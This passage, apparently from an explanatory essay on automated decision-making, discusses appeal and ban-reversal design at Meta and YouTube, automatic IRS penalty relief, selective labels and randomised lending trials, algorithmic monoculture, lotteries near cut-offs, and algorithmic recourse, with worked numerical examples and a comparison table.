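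A reviewer also needs more than two options. Meta's staff could either ban an account permanently or leave it to the strike system, so a reviewer who thought a ban too harsh had to let the person off almost entirely. The Board suggests adding a long but temporary suspension for serious cases with mitigating circumstances.

YouTube decides separately whether it removed a channel by mistake and whether the creator deserves another chance. Creators can appeal within a year of losing a channel, and reviewers then look again at the videos that caused the removal. Under a pilot YouTube announced in 2025, some creators can request a new channel once that year is over. The new channel starts with no subscribers, but creators can upload their old videos again if these follow the rules. Reviewers consider how severe or persistent the violations were and whether the creator harmed other users. The pilot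 excludes people removed for copyright infringement. A creator who thinks the removal was wrong can therefore appeal first without losing the chance to request a new channel. However, the criteria for a new channel are broad enough that two reviewers could easily reach different decisions on the same request.

### Turning repeated exceptions into a rule

If reviewers log a short reason for every exception, their institution can look for patterns. A lender that finds its officers often approve applicants because they have a new permanent contract can add this factor to its scoring model. Applicants with such a contract will then benefit even if their officer never thought to ask about one.

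In July 2026 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced that it would automatically cancel a first penalty for late filing or payment if the taxpayer had a clean record for the previous three years, and it is phasing in the change (IRS, 2026). For years it had generally granted this relief only to taxpayers who asked. Nearly 220,000 people got it in fiscal year 2025, but more than 1.5 million would have if it had been automatic, according to *A Long-Awaited Taxpayer Win* (2026), a blog post from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the watchdog inside the IRS. The watchdog's head, Erin Collins, said that the overwhelming majority of those who missed out had lower incomes (Bloomberg Tax's *IRS to Provide Automatic Penalty Relief Next Filing Season* (2025)).

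An ordinary disparity audit, which compares approval rates, could have missed this problem. Suppose 1,000 poorer and 1,000 richer taxpayers qualify for relief. Fifty of the poorer ones ask and 45 get it, while 300 of the richer ones ask and 270 get it. The IRS has approved 90% of requests from each group, so its staff look fair. But 27% of the richer taxpayers who qualified got relief, compared with 4.5% of the poorer ones. To find this gap, an auditor has to start from everyone who qualified, which requires a written definition of who qualifies.

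The new rule has its own flaw. The law also gives relief to people with reasonable cause, such as circumstances beyond their control, but the IRS applies the automatic relief first. Someone who files late for such a reason in the first year therefore uses up her automatic relief without needing it, and has none left if she files late again in the third year with no good reason. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants the IRS to let her swap one kind of relief for the other, but the IRS objects that considering individual reasons takes more staff. A rule written to replace one kind of exception can easily displace another. People can also plan around the rule, in this case by filing late without penalty every fourth year.

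### The people a system never learns about

An institution that logs its exceptions still learns nothing about the people who never got one. A lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to her, and an employer sees how someone works only by hiring her. Researchers call this the **selective labels** problem because the data carry a label such as "repaid" or "defaulted" only for the people the institution accepted (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). The problem also arises in medical testing, child welfare, policing and content moderation, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

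Suppose a lender earns 150 on a loan if the borrower repays it and loses 600 if she defaults, so it breaks even at a default rate of 150/750, or 20%. Its model predicts that 22% of a group of 1,000 applicants would default, so the lender refuses them all, and does the same every year. If the model is wrong, the lender will never get the evidence to correct it, because nobody in the group has a loan to repay.

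The lender could instead pick 100 of the 1,000 at random and lend to them.

| True default rate | Repay | Default | Result of the trial | Result of lending to the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 78 | 22 | −1,500 | −13,500 |
| 12% | 88 | 12 | +6,000 | +54,000 |

If the model is right, the lender loses about 1,500 and stops. If the true rate is 12%, it gains about 6,000 and learns that it was wrong to refuse the other 900 as a group. Lending to them too would bring the total gain to about 60,000. If these are the only two possibilities, the trial is worth running as long as the lender sees at least a 2.5% chance that the true rate is 12%.

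The lender has to choose the 100 applicants at random. If a loan officer picked the most promising ones, their repayments would show little about the rest. A trial of this size also can't reliably distinguish between similar default rates. With a true rate of 22%, about one trial in five would still produce 18 defaults or fewer, and the lender would wrongly conclude that the group was profitable. If the model is right, about 22 people will end up with a debt they can't repay and a new adverse record, which is a good reason to keep the trial loans small.

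Many lenders prefer to guess how refused applicants would have repaid, for instance by extrapolating from those they accepted. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice, called *reject inference*, as popular in credit lending. It adds no bad loans, but it assumes that refused applicants behave like accepted ones with similar files, and a trial would show whether they do. Another approach is to have the algorithm itself explore. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares a résumé screener that does this with a firm's existing practice and with an ordinary predictive model. The study also faced selective labels, because the firm had no interview results for applicants it hadn't interviewed.

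Some judges released nearly everyone, so the bail researchers could estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. When one model makes every decision, there are no outcomes from a more lenient decision-maker to learn from.

### One model across a whole sector

Trying another lender helps Dobbs only if that lender judges her differently. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is

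0.10^5 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model, it is one in ten.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman think that this difference in scale is the real moral problem with arbitrary algorithms. They argue that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the people she rejects, because she doesn't owe it to anyone to pursue her own aims efficiently. (Rejecting people for their race is wrong for other reasons, whether or not it serves her aims.) But when many employers use the same tool, it can shut a person out of a large part of the job market. Such a broad exclusion needs a justification, and a worthless criterion can't provide one. Even an accurate tool may not be justified, since the only argument for it is that it helps the company.

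The first half of the argument fits private lenders and employers better than public bodies, because a benefits office owes claimants a decision that follows the law, even if it makes a given mistake only once.

Creel and Hellman would start by preventing one company's algorithms from dominating a sector. That may not be enough, because rival models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman also suggest choosing among models at random, since several are often about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose one model overlooks Juan and another overlooks Alice, though both are well qualified. If every employer uses the first, Juan never gets an interview. If the software picks one of the two at random for each application, he and Alice will each get some interviews, and the employers will lose almost no accuracy.

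### Lotteries near the cut-off

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, extend this idea to goods that can't go to everyone who deserves them. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness concerns claims, meaning what people are owed on grounds such as need, merit or desert. If two patients need one kidney and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%, giving it to the first treats the second as if she had no claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both patients a real chance, with a better chance for the one whose claim is stronger.

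The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than another. A patient with a 1% chance of survival would still beat a patient with a 99% chance in one draw out of a hundred. Jain and colleagues therefore propose randomising only near the cut-off. With 100 places and 400 applicants, for example, the top 50 get places outright and the next 100 enter a weighted lottery for the other 50.

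One test of partial randomisation used Swiss data on who would stay unemployed for at least a year and so had the strongest claim to job-search help. Selecting the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right only about 63% of the time, and randomising half the places lowered that figure by just 0.8%. In a separate simulation with more than two decision-makers, a 2% loss in the same measure cut the share of people refused by every decision-maker by more than 20%.

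They also tried using uncertainty to choose who enters the lottery. They trained 11 models, each on half of the data, gave places to the people all 11 would pick, and drew lots among those only some would pick. With one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by lottery with a loss of only 0.2%. An agency that dislikes lotteries could instead send the files on which the models disagree to a human reviewer.

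One objection to a lottery is that it ignores what people deserve. A weighted lottery can give more deserving people better odds, but someone with a better claim can still lose to someone with a worse one. Jain and colleagues reply that predictions are too uncertain to show that the loser's claim was better. That reply is persuasive when the predictions are 51% and 49%, but it gets weaker as the gap widens.

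Another difficulty with lotteries is that many automated decisions don't ration anything scarce. A bank doesn't have a fixed number of loans, and Louisiana doesn't have a fixed number of paroles. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice because each defendant must be judged separately, not against the others. Random parole would also leave a prisoner who lost the draw with no reason to examine or dispute, and a victim with no reason for the release. A parole board that released people at random to test its model would be putting others at risk, whereas a lender running a similar test would mostly risk its own money. Louisiana's random assignment of panels already makes parole something of a lottery, but Jain and colleagues don't accept human inconsistency as a substitute for a designed lottery, because prejudice tends to concentrate the bad results on the same groups. A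 board could still learn from the differences among its members, as the bail researchers did, without releasing anyone at random.

### Telling people what to change

In **algorithmic recourse**, software looks for a refused person's route back by searching for changes that she could actually make and that would move her across the threshold. Suppose a lender's score starts at 640, adds one point for each month of on-time payments up to 36, and takes off 10 for every default a person has ever had. The threshold is 660. Someone with one default needs 30 punctual months, and the lender can tell her so. With two defaults, the most she can ever score is

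640 + 36 − 20 = 656,

so no honest advice exists. Researchers call this a **fixed prediction**.

A lender may not notice that its model gives some applicants a fixed prediction, one that nothing they do can change. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) argues that methods for generating advice usually allow for only simple limits on what people can change, so they overlook many of these cases. It proposes checking for fixed predictions before a model goes into use. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) extends the check from applicants in the data to every plausible applicant. It also points out that fixed predictions can be useful in content moderation, where the people trying hardest to change them may be spammers.

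*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) applied such a check to models that predict reoffending from 14 facts about a person. The check allowed even prior arrests to be erased, but 17.3% of the people one model predicted would reoffend still got that prediction with a clean criminal history, mainly because of their age at release and a marker for drug abuse. Real prisoners can't erase their arrests, so the share who can't change their prediction would be higher in practice. Louisiana's TIGER score consists almost entirely of facts from before the sentence, so it probably leaves even less that prisoners could be advised to change.

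Letting defaults expire solves part of this problem. If the lender counted only defaults from the last seven years, the person with two could reach 660 by waiting and paying on time, and the lender could tell her when. Retraining the model can make such advice wrong, so a lender that tells Dobbs to make 30 on-time payments should promise to judge her by the same formula when she comes back, even if a newer one would refuse her.

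### Comparing the designs

| Design | Main cost | Who can abuse it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Some lost accuracy | People who pace their violations; firms that keep old copies | Compare two dates |
| Hardship pause | Slower collection, staff to verify claims | People who invent a hardship | Run test cases through the live system |
| Referral to a person | Staff time on every case | Reviewers with favourites; people with contacts | Give several reviewers the same file |
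| Exception made into a rule | One analysis, then very little | People who plan around the rule | Compare those who qualified with those who benefited |
| Random trial or lottery | Losses on the trial, slightly worse choices | Whoever runs the draw | Repeat the draw from published random numbers |
| Recourse advice | Testing, and slower changes to the model | Applicants who change the input but not the behaviour | Follow up those who took the advice |

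The person affected can usually carry out only the first of these checks. The others need data that the institution holds, so an institution that abuses its own system is hard to catch. The Oversight Board has asked platforms to publish detailed figures on the accounts they disable and to tell each user what part automation played. A lottery can be made even more transparent. If the lender gives an auditor its random numbers before anyone applies, it can't keep redrawing until the applicants it prefers win.
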